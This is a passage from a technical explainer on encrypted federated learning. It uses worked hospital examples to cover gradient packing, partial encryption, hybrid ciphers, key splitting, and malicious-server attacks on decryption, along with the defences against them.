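Connection speed can matter more than any of this. Sending the encrypted ResNet-50 update would take under three seconds at 592 MB per second, the speed Jin and colleagues used for machines in one Amazon cloud region. At 15.6 MB per second, their figure for a link between the western United States and northern Europe, it would take about 100 seconds, twice as long as the encrypted computation. Hu and Li found that full encryption made training ResNet-18, a smaller image model, 17 times slower over a simulated 100-megabit connection.

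### Packing gradients into one Paillier ciphertext

Paillier wastes space by using a 2,048-bit slot to carry one 32-bit number. BatchCrypt packs many gradients into each slot, arranged so that one addition still adds each gradient separately to its counterpart.

Hospitals A and C can do this in decimal. In tenths, A's weights are 16 and 2, and C's are 14 and −2. Each weight gets three digits, so C's −2 wraps round to 998. A encrypts 016002 and C encrypts 014998. The sum is 031000, which reads as 31 and 0, but the right answer is 30 and 0. The right-hand field has carried a 1 into its neighbour. A spare digit between the fields catches the carry:

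0160002 + 0140998 = 0301000

This reads as 030, a spare digit to ignore, and 000.

BatchCrypt does the same in binary, with 16 bits for each gradient, two spare bits between adjacent gradients and 100 gradients in a ciphertext. Rounding a gradient to 16 bits requires a fixed range, so participants first clip extreme values. Widening this range clips fewer gradients but makes the rounding coarser. The server chooses the limits for each layer of the network using the minimum, maximum and count that participants report.

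Zhang and colleagues tested the method with nine participants in five Amazon data centres on three continents. Each participant had a cloud machine with 16 virtual processors and no graphics processor. The baseline was FATE's Paillier encryption with a 2,048-bit key and one gradient per ciphertext. The table gives the time and traffic for one training step.

| Model | Weights | FATE | BatchCrypt | No encryption |
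|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-layer image classifier | 102,000 | 212 s, 1.1 GB | 9.1 s, 17 MB | 5.5 s |
| AlexNet (images) | 1.25 million | 2,726 s, 13.4 GB | 38.5 s, 190 MB | 9.8 s |
| LSTM (text) | 4.02 million | 8,777 s, 45.2 GB | 94.6 s, 450 MB | 12.8 s |

AlexNet reached 74.0% accuracy with 16-bit rounding, the same as without encryption, but 71.5% with 8-bit rounding.

BatchCrypt was 23 to 93 times faster than FATE, but this was due as much to FATE's unpacked ciphertexts as to BatchCrypt's design. CKKS already packs thousands of weights into each ciphertext, so a system that uses it would not see a similar gain. The comparison also used a key shorter than the 3,072 bits that NCC Group recommends. In Zhang and colleagues' own benchmark, encryption with a 3,072-bit key took 2.7 times as long.

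*FLASHE* (2021) instead replaces Paillier with a lighter additive scheme that uses the same secret key to encrypt and decrypt. When built into FATE, it took at most 6% longer than unencrypted training and added no network traffic.

### Encrypting only some of the weights

The time CKKS takes and the data it produces grow roughly in proportion to the number of weights it encrypts, so leaving most weights unencrypted avoids most of the overhead. Jin and colleagues tested this on the same desktop processor with a Vision Transformer, an image model with 86 million weights. Full encryption took 112.5 seconds and produced a 5.35 GB update. Encrypting 10% of the weights reduced this to 30.9 seconds and 844 MB, compared with 17.7 seconds and 330 MB without encryption.

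FedML-HE tries to encrypt only the weights that reveal the most about the training data. Before training, each participant measures how much each weight's gradient changes when the correct answer for a training example changes. A gradient that changes more presumably carries more information about the example. The participants encrypt these measurements, the server adds them up, and during training everyone encrypts only the weights with the highest totals.

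When MaskCrypt encrypts a weight in one round, the server can still use the last value it could read. Each participant therefore looks for the weights whose old values would most worsen the model's predictions on that participant's data. It ranks the weights by multiplying each one's gradient by the difference between its old and new values. If hospital A's slope has moved from 1.0 to 1.6 and returning to 1.0 would sharply raise the loss, the slope is a good weight to encrypt.

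All participants need to encrypt the same positions. If one encrypted the first half of the model and another the second half, every weight in the sum would be encrypted and the saving would disappear. CKKS also packs the chosen weights together, so the server can't separate one to match it with another participant's. MaskCrypt merges the participants' ranked lists by taking the first choice from each, then the second, until the quota is full. In Hu and Li's tests, encrypting 20% of ResNet-18 instead of all of it reduced the update from 872 MB to 210 MB, compared with 43 MB unencrypted.

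### What the unencrypted weights reveal

If a tenth of an update is encrypted, the server can still read the rest, and simple algebra suggests that this may be enough to expose the data. The relation that exposed hospital A's patient also holds for a unit with several inputs. As *SSGD* (2020) sets out, each weight's gradient is its input value times the offset's gradient. Suppose the patient had three laboratory values, 3, 6 and 1, and the offset's gradient was −2. The weights' gradients would be −6, −12 and −2. If A encrypts only the offset's gradient, the server can no longer divide by it, but it still learns that the values are in the ratio 3 : 6 : 1. If it knows one value from elsewhere, it can calculate the other two. If the inputs were the pixels of an image, the server would recover all of them up to a common scale factor.

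Encrypting only some of a language model's layers can also expose which words a phone's owner typed. *Deep Leakage from Gradients* (2019) points out that non-zero gradients in the layer that turns words into numbers reveal those words, so encrypting other layers does not hide the words.

Defenders of partial encryption reply that real attacks fail. Jin and colleagues attacked LeNet, an image classifier with 88,648 weights, by searching for pictures that would reproduce the unencrypted gradients. Encrypting the most sensitive 10% of the weights stopped the attack, but when the weights were chosen at random, 42.5% had to be encrypted. For BERT, encrypting the most sensitive 30% gave better protection than encrypting a random 75%. Hu and Li found that encrypting 1% of the weights was enough to turn reconstructed pictures into noise if MaskCrypt chose the weights, while encrypting a random 16%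 left much of the picture visible.

Another test used membership inference, in which an attacker guesses whether a particular record was in the training data. On two image datasets, encrypting 5% of the weights made the attack little better than random guessing. Two other datasets, of shopping and hospital records, required encrypting 25%.

These results show that the choice of weights matters a great deal, but they are weaker evidence that the chosen share is safe. The attacks that tried to reconstruct pictures were all searches, whereas the cascade attack calculates its answer directly from the first layer. Jin and colleagues recommend encrypting the first and last layers as well as the most sensitive 30% of weights, which should stop the cascade. But on the tabular models most exposed to that attack, this would save little over encrypting everything. A network with 6,000 inputs and 1,000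 first-layer units has six million weights in that layer, probably most of the model.

There may be no safe threshold for how much to encrypt. In *HADES* (2026), which encrypts selected features of the data instead of weights, a search attack reconstructed the data perfectly when nothing was encrypted and did steadily worse as more features were encrypted.

A proof would be stronger evidence of privacy than a list of failed attacks, and two groups have attempted one. Jin and colleagues use differential privacy, which measures leakage by how much one person's record can change the odds of any output. They assume that participants add random noise to every exposed weight and that the weights' sensitivities are spread evenly between zero and a maximum. Encrypting the most sensitive fraction p of the weights then lowers the limit on leakage to (1 − p)² of its original value. This is a modest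 gain, with 81% of the original limit left after encrypting a tenth of the weights and 49% after encrypting three tenths. The gain should be larger in practice because real sensitivities are less even, and many of LeNet's weights had almost none.

Huang and colleagues derived a minimum for the error of any reconstruction, again on the assumption that participants add noise to whatever they leave in the clear:

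E ≥ m / (D(1 − z)G/σ² + λ)

E is the expected squared error, and m is the number of values in a training example. D is the number of weights in the model, z is the share of them that is encrypted, and σ is the standard deviation of the noise. G is the largest squared sensitivity of an exposed gradient to the data, and λ reflects how much the attacker could guess about the data in advance.

Encrypting 90% of the weights divides D(1 − z) by ten, so the guaranteed error rises at most tenfold unless G also falls. The noise has a larger effect because the formula squares it, and the guaranteed error approaches zero as the noise does. Noise of 10⁻⁶ did not harm training, but noise of 10⁻³ raised the final loss of ResNet-18 from 1.64 to 2.55. For ResNet-18 and MobileNetV3, another image model, the guaranteed error stayed low up to 90% encryption.

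A low guarantee does not mean that an attack will succeed, and the attacks that Huang and colleagues ran had higher error as they encrypted more. But for models of ordinary size, the case for partial encryption still depends on the failure of the particular attacks that were tried.

The case for encrypting only some of the weights is even weaker if the aim is to hide the model. In FedML-HE, the server adds up the unencrypted weights, so it can read most of the global model. In MaskCrypt, participants decrypt the encrypted part of the sum and return it to the server, which then has the whole model. Hu and Li found that even in a single participant's update, hiding a random 25% of the weights left a model that was 95% accurate on the shopping training data. Accuracy fell to 4% when MaskCrypt chose which 25% to hide. Neither group tested whether a thief could repair such a model with further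 training.

Sending a smaller update avoids the problem, because participants can then encrypt all of it. One common technique, LoRA, leaves a large model's weights fixed and trains small add-on matrices. Jin and colleagues found that this made BERT's updates 96% smaller. The same reduction would bring the 420 GB in the seven-billion-weight example down to about 17 GB.

### Moving the work to the server

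In a hybrid scheme, participants encrypt their weights with a symmetric cipher instead of homomorphic encryption. Symmetric ciphers are fast, use one secret key, and produce ciphertexts hardly larger than the data. The server then converts these into homomorphic ciphertexts without decrypting them.

Suppose hospital A hides a weight of 16 by adding a secret number, 71, modulo 100. It sends the server the result, 87, and a homomorphic encryption of 71. The server subtracts the encrypted 71 from 87 to get a homomorphic encryption of 16, without seeing either 16 or 71. A would save nothing if it had to send a separate encrypted secret number for every weight, so it uses a cipher that expands one short key into as many secret numbers as the model needs. A sends only the encrypted key with its masked weights, and the server must expand the key while it is still encrypted. This requires repeated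 multiplication of ciphertexts, which plain averaging does not.

In *Federated Learning*, Correia, Silva and colleagues (2025) built such a system from PASTA, a cipher designed for this purpose, and the BFV homomorphic scheme. They trained a digit classifier of about 8,000 weights with 12 participants, four of whom trained in each round, on a Google Colab machine with a 2.2 GHz Intel Xeon processor. They used BFV alone as the baseline.

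| | PASTA and BFV | BFV alone |
|---|---|---|
| Participant: encryption | 0.33 s | 3.18 s |
| Participant: whole round, including 10.7 s of training | 12.5 s | 17.9 s |
| Server: converting one update | 1,451 s | none |
| Server: whole round | 5,804 s | 0.09 s |
| Accuracy after ten rounds | 97.6% | 98.0% |

Uploads shrank more than 2,000-fold, but total traffic only halved because the server still returned the new model as BFV ciphertexts. The baseline may also have been wasteful. Correia and colleagues list a ring degree of 16,384, which lets one BFV ciphertext hold about twice as many numbers as the model has weights. The savings would probably have been much smaller against a fully packed baseline.

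The reported server overhead is a factor of about 15,621 per participant, which is the time to convert one update divided by the time BFV needed to add all four. Over a whole round, the hybrid server took about 62,000 times as long as BFV alone. Conversion time grew in proportion to the number of weights, so a million-weight model would need about 50 hours per participant per round on the same machine. Splitting the work among many processors would shorten the wait but not reduce the total computation.

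The cipher works modulo 65,537, which imposes another limit. To keep sums of 8-bit weights below that number, the number of participants in a round times the number of data batches each one holds could not exceed 256. The experiment used 4 × 63 = 252.

For now, hybrid encryption suits very small models on devices whose upload is the bottleneck, provided the server can take a long time to do its work.

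### Faster hardware

Recent gains from hardware are smaller than those from packing. The European research project AERO (2026) announced AXHEL, a University of Pisa library that speeds up the modular and polynomial arithmetic in Microsoft SEAL, a widely used homomorphic encryption library. On Arm Neoverse server processors, the main arithmetic routines ran about 1.5 times faster. This figure does not measure the speedup of a complete training round.

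Dedicated chips could bring larger speedups. In *FLASH*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2023) designed an accelerator for federated learning between organisations and estimated that a custom chip would be 23.6 times faster than their own prototype on a reprogrammable chip. This ratio does not show how much faster the custom chip would be than an ordinary processor.

Faster arithmetic also does not make the messages smaller. If every step of Llama 2's encrypted aggregation ran 1.5 times faster, the 3.6 hours that Jin and colleagues measured would fall to 2.4, but sending one participant's 417 GB update over their transatlantic link would still take more than seven hours.

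## Who holds the decryption key, and how a malicious server can misuse decryption

Encryption hides an update only from parties who can neither decrypt it nor get someone else to decrypt it, so its protection depends on who holds the key and what the key holders agree to decrypt.

A lattice ciphertext reduced to single numbers is enough to follow both points. Each hospital multiplies its w, in tenths, by its record count to get the message m. It then picks a random u and a little noise e, and computes

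v = u·s + 10m + e mod 10,000

The secret key s is 37 in this example, and the last column adds up the other three.

| | Hospital A | Hospital B | Hospital C | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Message m | 16 | 48 | 70 | 134 |
| Noise e | 2 | −1 | 1 | 2 |
| Random part u (sent) | 4,120 | 730 | 2,551 | 7,401 |
| Mask u·s | 2,440 | 7,010 | 4,387 | 3,837 |
| Masked message v (sent) | 2,602 | 7,489 | 5,088 | 5,179 |

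Anyone who knows s can multiply 7,401 by 37 to get the mask, subtract it from 5,179 and get 1,342. This rounds to 1,340, so the total is 134 and the new w is 1.34.

### One key for everyone

Phong and colleagues' protocol gives every hospital the same private key. If B passes that key, 37, to the server, the server can decrypt A's pair (4,120, 2,602) and every other update it has stored or will receive under that key. In *PriVeriFL*, Wang, Polato and colleagues (2024) acknowledge this weakness in the simpler of their two designs and split the key in the other.

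A shared key is risky even when the server is honest. *Towards Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning using Hybrid Homomorphic Encryption* (Costa, Correia and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from hybrid encryption, where a participant encrypts its weights with a fast cipher and sends the cipher's key under homomorphic encryption. If Eve, another participant, intercepts Alice's message, she can use their shared homomorphic key to decrypt Alice's cipher key, and then use the cipher key to decrypt Alice's weights.

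Costa and colleagues fix this by having Alice either hide her cipher key behind a mask that the server also knows or encrypt it again with the server's RSA public key. The mask added negligible overhead in a test with 12 participants. If the server colludes with Eve, it can remove the extra layer for her, but Costa and colleagues assume the two do not collude.

### Splitting the key

In threshold decryption, each participant holds a piece of the key, and nobody ever assembles the whole. Checri, Sirdey and colleagues, in *On the practical CPAD security of “exact” and threshold FHE schemes*, describe the version that underlies Lattigo, an open-source encryption library. With the hospitals' numbers, it works like this:

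1. Each hospital picks its own secret key. A picks 12, B picks 20 and C picks 5. The joint key is their sum, 37, which no hospital knows.
2. The hospitals agree on a random number p. A publishes 12p plus a little noise, B publishes 20p plus noise, and C publishes 5p plus noise. These add up to 37p plus noise, which is an encryption of zero and serves as the joint public key. To encrypt a message, a hospital multiplies p and the joint public key by the same small random number, then adds fresh noise to both and its scaled message to the second.
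3. The server adds up the ciphertexts and sends the summed u, 7,401, to all three hospitals.
4. Each hospital multiplies 7,401 by its own key, adds a little noise and returns the result, its decryption share. A returns 8,813, B returns 8,018 and C returns 7,007.
5. The server adds the shares, which gives 3,838 modulo 10,000, and subtracts this from 5,179. The result, 1,341, rounds to 1,340, so the total is again 134.

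The noise in step 4, called smudging noise, protects the individual keys. Without it, A would return exactly 8,812, and the server could find the only key that gives 8,812 when multiplied by 7,401.

If B colludes with the server now, B can reveal only its own key, 20, which does not decrypt anything. But all three hospitals have to take part in step 4, so if C uploads its update and then loses its connection, nobody can decrypt the sum.

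Shamir's secret sharing solves this problem. During setup, each hospital hides its key by choosing a line whose height at zero equals the key. It then gives each hospital the line's height at a different position.

| | Line | Given to A (position 1) | Given to B (position 2) | Given to C (position 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's key, 12 | 12 + 3x | 15 | 18 | 21 |
| B's key, 20 | 20 + 6x | 26 | 32 | 38 |
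| C's key, 5 | 5 + 2x | 7 | 9 | 11 |
| Total | 37 + 11x | 48 | 59 | 70 |

Each hospital keeps the total of its column. Any two totals determine the line and therefore the joint key. A's total of 48 and B's total of 59 give a key of 2 × 48 − 59 = 37. If C drops out, A multiplies 7,401 by 2 × 48 and B multiplies it by −59, which gives 496 and 3,341. They add smudging noise as before. The two results add up to 3,837, the correct mask, and neither hospital has learned the key. C's update still counts because it is already in the sum.

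A hospital could sabotage the setup by handing out heights that do not lie on one line. *Distributed additive encryption and quantization for privacy preserving federated deep learning* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2021) adds a check that lets the recipients detect this and complain, and the group excludes anyone who receives too many complaints. This removes the need for a trusted outsider to create the keys. Zhu and colleagues still assume that the server and all participants follow the protocol after setup.

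The threshold is a compromise, because any group of participants large enough to decrypt can also collude to read everything. With a threshold of two, A and B can decrypt C's update if the server gives it to them. Zhu and colleagues set the threshold above half of the participants. In Wang and colleagues' design, a server that colludes with fewer participants than the threshold cannot read an honest participant's update.

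### Separate keys combined at decryption

In multi-key encryption, each participant encrypts with its own key, and all of them must cooperate to decrypt the sum. The obvious method, in which each participant sends the server its mask with a little noise added, is unsafe because the server can recover each participant's value. Suppose A's key is 12. Its mask is 4,120 × 12, which leaves 9,440, and it sends a v of 9,602. To help decrypt the sum, A later sends the server its mask with noise, 9,441. The server still has A's original ciphertext, so it can subtract 9,441 from 9,602 to get 161, which reveals A's value of 16.

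Ma, Naas and colleagues (2022) point out in *Privacy-preserving federated learning based on multi-key homomorphic encryption* that an earlier multi-key version of CKKS needs an additional secure protocol at this step. Its summed ciphertexts also grow with the number of participants, to 101 parts for 100 participants instead of the usual two. In their own version, xMK-CKKS, everyone encrypts with the sum of all the public keys, so each participant's decryption share works only on the summed ciphertext, which again has two parts.

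This makes xMK-CKKS very similar to threshold decryption that needs every key holder. Each participant's update stays private if the server colludes with fewer than N − 1 of the N participants. No protocol could do better, since N − 1 colluders can subtract their own updates from the sum to get the last one. The weakness is again that one lost connection stops decryption.

| | One shared key | Split key with threshold t | Separate keys |
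|---|---|---|---|
| Who can decrypt | Any participant | Any t participants together | Only all participants together |
| Server colludes with one participant | They read every update | They read no single update if t is at least 2 | They read no single update if there are at least 3 participants |
| A participant drops out after uploading | No effect | No effect while t remain | Nobody can decrypt the sum |

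The second row assumes that the key holders decrypt only the true sum. A malicious server can try to make them decrypt something else.

### Ciphertexts that anyone can alter

Cryptographers usually define secrecy as a game. The attacker chooses two messages, receives an encryption of one and has to say which. It can also encrypt any message with the public key. If no practical attacker does noticeably better than guessing, the scheme is secure against chosen-plaintext attack, or CPA-secure. This game models an eavesdropper well, but a server that sends ciphertexts to key holders and sees the results has more power.

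A harder version of the game, called CCA2, also lets the attacker have any ciphertext decrypted except the one it has to identify. No homomorphic scheme can pass this test, because the attacker can add an encryption of 1 to the forbidden ciphertext, have the resulting new ciphertext decrypted, and subtract 1. The attack relies on the ability to calculate on ciphertexts, so designers cannot prevent it without removing that ability. Checri and colleagues note that the fully homomorphic schemes in practical use are only CPA-secure and fail completely against an attacker who can have chosen ciphertexts decrypted.

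A server in federated learning can exploit this without altering anything. In step 3 of threshold decryption, it is supposed to send the hospitals the summed u, 7,401. Suppose it sends A's u, 4,120, instead. Both numbers look random, so B and C cannot tell which one they received. A would recognise its own number if it checked, but the server can prevent this by adding a fresh encryption of zero. The calculation below omits this step for simplicity.

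The hospitals multiply 4,120 by their keys, which gives 9,440, 2,400 and 600, and add their smudging noise. The server adds the shares to get 2,441 and subtracts this from A's v, 2,602. The result is 161, so A's w is 1.6. The server does the same for b and gets 0.2. In the unencrypted round, it recovered A's patient record from these same numbers.

The server can keep the hospitals from noticing a strange new model by adding its own encryption of 118 to A's ciphertext, so that the result is 134, and subtracting 118 afterwards. It could also cheat less openly by asking the hospitals to decrypt the true sum, then claiming that A had dropped out and asking for the sum of the other two. The difference between 134 and 118 is A's 16. Key holders therefore need to check that the first decryption is of the true sum and refuse a second in the same round.

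In Phong and colleagues' protocol, the participants decrypt and the server never sees the result. If the server substituted A's encrypted update for the ciphertext they were meant to decrypt, B and C would see A's update, but the server would learn nothing unless one of them colluded with it.

### How a CKKS result reveals the key

Even if the server follows the protocol and the key holders decrypt only the true sum, publishing the result can reveal the secret key. Li and Micciancio (2021), in *On the Security of Homomorphic Encryption on Approximate Numbers*, found this flaw in CKKS, which does not remove the noise when it decrypts.

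In the hospitals' example, a CKKS-style decryption of the sum would return 1,342 instead of 1,340. The server knows v, so it can subtract:

5,179 − 1,342 = 3,837

This is exactly the mask, u·s. The server also knows that u is 7,401, and the only s that gives 3,837 is 37. Rounding would have prevented this, because 5,179 − 1,340 gives 3,839, which differs from the mask by an unknown amount of noise.

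A real key has thousands of coefficients, but a single ciphertext provides thousands of equations, one for each coefficient. If the equations are independent, ordinary algebra solves them. The attacker needs only a ciphertext and its unrounded decryption, not the message. A server that adds up encrypted updates and then receives the decrypted model has both.

Li and Micciancio tested the attack on four open-source libraries: HEAAN, SEAL, HElib and PALISADE. They calculated functions such as the variance of 32,768 encrypted numbers and tried to recover the key from the result. With most settings, they recovered it within seconds in all 100 attempts. The exceptions were mainly settings where converting the result to ordinary computer numbers introduced too much rounding error.

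In one example, hospitals upload encrypted records to a cloud service that answers approved statistical queries. Even if an answer reveals nothing about any patient, the investigator who receives it may be able to calculate the key and decrypt the records of every hospital. OpenFHE's *Making CKKS More Secure* applies the same warning to data owners who receive a model computed from their combined data.

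None of this contradicts the proof that CKKS is CPA-secure, because the CPA definition assumes the attacker never sees a decryption. Li and Micciancio therefore proposed a stricter definition, CPA-D, in which the attacker also sees the decrypted results of honest calculations on messages it knows. For an exact scheme, seeing these results should not matter, because the attacker can compute them itself.

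### Exact schemes reveal the key through errors

Li and Micciancio believed that exact schemes such as BFV and BGV met the stricter definition automatically. Cheon, Choe and colleagues (2024) and, independently, Checri and colleagues (2024) showed that they do not. These schemes round correctly only while the noise stays small, and an attacker can use the errors that occur when it grows to measure the noise.

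Suppose the server encrypts 0 with the public key and the ciphertext has noise of 2, which the server does not know. It adds the ciphertext to itself, which doubles the noise to 4, and has the result decrypted. This rounds to 0, as it should. With three copies, the noise is 6, which rounds to 10 and decrypts to 1. Twice the noise is therefore less than 5 and three times the noise is at least 5, so the noise must be 2. Subtracting it from v gives the exact mask, and the attack continues as with CKKS. (Checri and colleagues used a version in which the sign of the noise is not visible, and compared pairs of ciphertexts to find those with the same sign.)

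| Library and scheme | Coefficients in the key | Decryptions needed | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEAL, BFV | 4,096 | 664,138 | 1 min 20 s |
| OpenFHE, BFV | 16,384 | 6,630,736 | 75 min 30 s |
| TFHElib, TFHE | 630 | 203,879 | 0.2 s |

HElib's version of BGV resisted the attack because it estimates the noise in ciphertexts and does not decrypt them if the estimate is too high.

This attack threatens encrypted averaging less than the attack on CKKS, which can succeed with a single honestly computed result. A model with a million weights needs about 245 ciphertexts per round, so the server would need roughly 2,700 rounds to get 664,138 decryptions. It would spend those rounds on its own test ciphertexts instead of training a model, and the participants would probably notice. Checri and colleagues note that an attacker could speed this up by using every coefficient of each result.

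### Hiding the key with more noise

The usual repair is to add fresh noise to the decrypted result before anyone sees it. Li, Micciancio and colleagues (2022), in *Securing Approximate Homomorphic Encryption Using Differential Privacy*, proved that this makes CKKS meet the stricter definition if the noise is large enough for the worst case, and that much less noise would not be enough.

The noise takes up about 75 bits of each result, or about 45 bits if designers require the usual 128-bit security against attacks limited by computing power but only 64-bit security against what an attacker with unlimited computing power could infer. Either amount would overwhelm a weight stored at a 40-bit scale, so the scale and the modulus have to grow. Adding 75 bits to the 120-bit modulus used earlier would increase the ciphertext from 246 kB to about 400 kB, and adding 45 bits would increase it to about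 338 kB.

Threshold decryption needs similarly large smudging noise, since every key holder sees the results. Checri and colleagues explain that for 128-bit security, this noise should be about 2⁶⁴ times as large as the noise already in the ciphertext. Lattigo's default was far smaller, and with five key holders it only slowed their attack from under seven minutes to about 18 minutes.

For exact schemes, rounding removes the smudging noise if the modulus is large enough. Checri and colleagues measured the overhead for BFV with five key holders. At a multiplicative depth of one, the modulus had to grow from 120 to 153 bits, and each multiplication took 28% longer. At a depth of three, the ring degree had to double, and multiplications took 3.2 times as long. Averaging doesn't multiply ciphertexts, so its overhead should be close to the lower figure.

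In CKKS, the noise stays in the result. Checri and colleagues conclude that this noise would make results based on 64-bit data useless, which makes threshold CKKS much less attractive. A larger scale avoids that problem but reduces the efficiency that makes designers choose CKKS.

Libraries can save space by sizing the noise for an average calculation instead of the worst case, but this is unsafe. *Key Recovery Attacks on Approximate Homomorphic Encryption with Non-Worst-Case Noise Flooding Countermeasures* (Guo, Nabokov and colleagues, 2024) recovered a key from OpenFHE with one shared result, although the library had adopted the noise formula of Li and colleagues. Average estimates assume that independent errors partly cancel. An attacker who can choose the calculation could add one ciphertext to itself 100 times, which multiplies its noise by 100 instead of the factor of about ten expected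 for independent errors.

The repairs may not fully protect more complicated calculations. Liu, Wang and Fisch (2025), in *IND-CPA-D of Relaxed Functional Bootstrapping*, recovered keys within ten minutes from systems that use a faster, less exact form of bootstrapping, even when decryption errors were extremely unlikely. Their fix adds almost no overhead. The attack matters mainly for systems that keep the model encrypted throughout training, since these often use bootstrapping. Alexandru, Al Badawi and colleagues (2024) describe "a lot of confusion" about how to set up CKKS securely for a given application.

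Larger noise protects the key but does not prevent ciphertext substitution. The key holders' noise is small enough to leave a correct sum readable, so A's update is also readable if the server submits A's ciphertext in place of the encrypted sum.

### Participants who do not exist

Kairouz and colleagues warned that a server can also expose a participant's update by inventing all the other participants and subtracting their contributions from the sum. With threshold decryption, if the invented participants hold enough pieces of the key, the server can decrypt every individual update without help from the real participants.

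Gilbert (2022), in *Secure Aggregation Is Not All You Need*, describes three ways to do this against protocols with cancelling masks:

- **Impersonation.** The server gives each participant false public keys for the others. It then reads their messages and passes them on.
- **Biased selection.** The server registers many fake participants and picks enough of them for a round to reconstruct the real participants' secrets.
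- **False dropouts.** If an outsider picks the participants, the server disconnects real ones until its fakes are numerous enough. If that fails, it abandons the round and waits for a better one.

He then argues that no secure aggregation protocol can protect against a malicious server without a trusted third party. If participant A can reach the others only through the server, the server may be impersonating all of them. In that case, A is computing the result with only the server, which knows its own input and the result. If the result is the average of two numbers, the server can double it and subtract its own number to get A's.

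The argument is sound and applies equally to homomorphic encryption and garbled circuits. It would apply even with the hypothetical trusted third party that cryptographers use as a benchmark, because the correct output reveals A's number. But it assumes that A cannot tell real participants from invented ones.

This attack fails if participants can verify one another's identities without relying on the server, and if enough of them are independent of the server. Three hospitals can meet these conditions fairly easily. Their staff can exchange public keys in person, and hospital A then encrypts only for B and C and accepts only messages they have signed. The server can still delay or block messages, but it cannot impersonate B or C.

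Phones need a certification authority, an organisation that vouches for which key belongs to whom. Gilbert objects that this only shifts trust to the authority, which might collude with the server or be deceived. He cites a compromised authority that issued a false certificate for Google, which allowed Iran to spy on its citizens' traffic to Google. Even a genuine certificate proves only that a key belongs to a registered phone, and the company that runs the server could register thousands of phones.

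Gilbert proposes that participants instead add random noise to their updates before sending them. When the server averages n updates, the noise shrinks by a factor of √n, so with 10,000 phones it falls to a hundredth. This protects A even if every other participant is fake, because A adds its own noise. The method works much better for large groups than for small ones. With three hospitals, the noise would fall by less than half, so enough noise to hide one hospital's update would probably also spoil the model.

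### Different models for different participants

Even when all the participants are real, the server can isolate one by sending them different models. Suppose the hospitals train a neural network with ReLU units. The server sends A the real model but sends B and C copies with first-layer offsets so low that every first-layer unit stays off, which makes their first-layer gradients zero.

Everyone follows the protocol and the server receives the correct sum, but the first-layer part of that sum comes from A alone. Gradient inversion by direct calculation uses that part. The attack works equally well against cancelling masks and threshold decryption, as long as the server can read the sum.

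Participants can detect this by each computing a short fingerprint of the model they received and sending it to the others in a signed message. Any difference in the models changes the fingerprint. In a masking protocol, they can also use the fingerprint to generate their masks, so that the masks cancel only if the models match. Neither check helps if the server sends everyone the same doctored model, as the cheating server did in the cascade attack.

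### Checking what the server did

Rajabi and Toorani (2026), in *Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning on Clinical EEG Data*, combine several defences for medical institutions that jointly train a model on recordings of brain activity. The server must commit to the list of participants' public keys by publishing a short fingerprint of it. The server can then prove to each participant that a particular key is on the list, but it cannot show different lists to different participants. Participants also sign messages confirming who is in the round, which makes it harder to lie about dropouts. These checks ensure that participants see the same list, but not that everyone on it is independent of the server.

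A separate party, called a notary, helps participants check the sum. At the start of each round, it publishes a seed from which everyone generates the same random numbers, one for each weight. Suppose these are 3 for w and 7 for b. Each hospital multiplies its w by 3 and its b by 7, adds the results and sends the total, called a tag, to the notary.

| | w | b | Tag: 3w + 7b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | 16 | 2 | 62 |
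| Hospital B | 48 | 4 | 172 |
| Hospital C | 70 | −10 | 140 |
| Sum | 134 | −4 | 374 |

The notary adds up the tags and announces 374. If the server returns (134, −4), the hospitals calculate 3 × 134 − 7 × 4 = 374 and accept the result. If the server returns (144, −4), they get 404 and reject it.

This catches mistakes and careless tampering, but a server that knows the random numbers can choose a false total that passes, such as (141, −7), which also gives 374. The notary could prevent this by withholding the seed until the server has committed to a total. The check also covers only the participants whom the server lists as contributors, so it does not reveal whether the server has unfairly left someone out.

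*Efficient Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Federated Machine Learning* (Behnia, Chow and colleagues, 2023) uses homomorphic commitments to check the sum. A commitment fixes a number without revealing it. In simplified form, A publishes g¹⁶, B publishes g⁴⁸ and C publishes g⁷⁰, where g is a public number and all arithmetic is modulo a large prime. Their product is g¹³⁴, so anyone can check the server's total against it. The real commitments also contain random factors, for the same reason that Paillier ciphertexts do. They use a secret number that the participants share and the server does not know.

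Several assisting nodes help to remove the masks, and the protocol keeps updates private if at least one of them is honest. Its check on the sum relies on the stronger assumption that the server does not collude with any participant, because a colluding participant could give the server the shared secret or vouch for false data.

Wang and colleagues combine a similar homomorphic fingerprint with signatures, so the data needed for the check do not grow with the model's size. Their design relies on a trusted certification authority.

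All three checks compare the server's final result with what the participants sent. By then, a server that substituted ciphertexts may already have read A's update, so key holders have to check the ciphertext before they decrypt it. In the simplest method, every participant signs its ciphertext, and each key holder downloads all of them and adds them up. With 100 participants and a million weights, each key holder would download about 6 GB per round instead of 60 MB. Homomorphic fingerprints of the ciphertexts could in principle reduce this to a short check, in which key holders combine the signed fingerprints and compare the result with the sum they are asked to decrypt.

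## Training a model that stays encrypted throughout

Encrypted aggregation hides the updates, but participants still decrypt the global model in every round to train it. Hiding the model from them too requires training it while it is encrypted. Each participant receives encrypted weights and computes the predictions, the gradient and the new weights as ciphertexts. Its own records can stay unencrypted because they never leave its computer. The participants also split the decryption key so that none of them can decrypt the model alone.

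Two related systems let several parties jointly train a model that stays encrypted throughout. Froelicher, Troncoso-Pastoriza and colleagues (2020), in *Scalable Privacy-Preserving Distributed Learning*, built SPINDLE for regression models. Sav, Pyrgelis and colleagues (2020), in *POSEIDON*, extended the approach to neural networks.

### One gradient step on an encrypted weight

Suppose hospital A trains a model with a single weight, y = wx. It receives an encryption of w = 1.0 and has the same patient as before, with x = 3 and y = 5. The learning rate is again 0.1.

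| Result | Hidden value | What A does to the ciphertext | Multiplications so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | 3.0 | Multiplies the encrypted w by 3 | 1 |
| Error | −2.0 | Subtracts 5 | 1 |
| Change | −0.6 | Multiplies by 0.1 × 3 = 0.3 | 2 |
| New weight | 1.6 | Subtracts the change from the encrypted w | 2 |

A knows its patient and every operation it performed, but it never sees 1.0 or 1.6. The subtractions use almost none of the ciphertext's modulus, but each multiplication uses up part of it because CKKS rescales the ciphertext afterward. Cryptographers measure the remaining modulus in levels. A ciphertext with six levels allows six successive multiplications, or three of these training steps.

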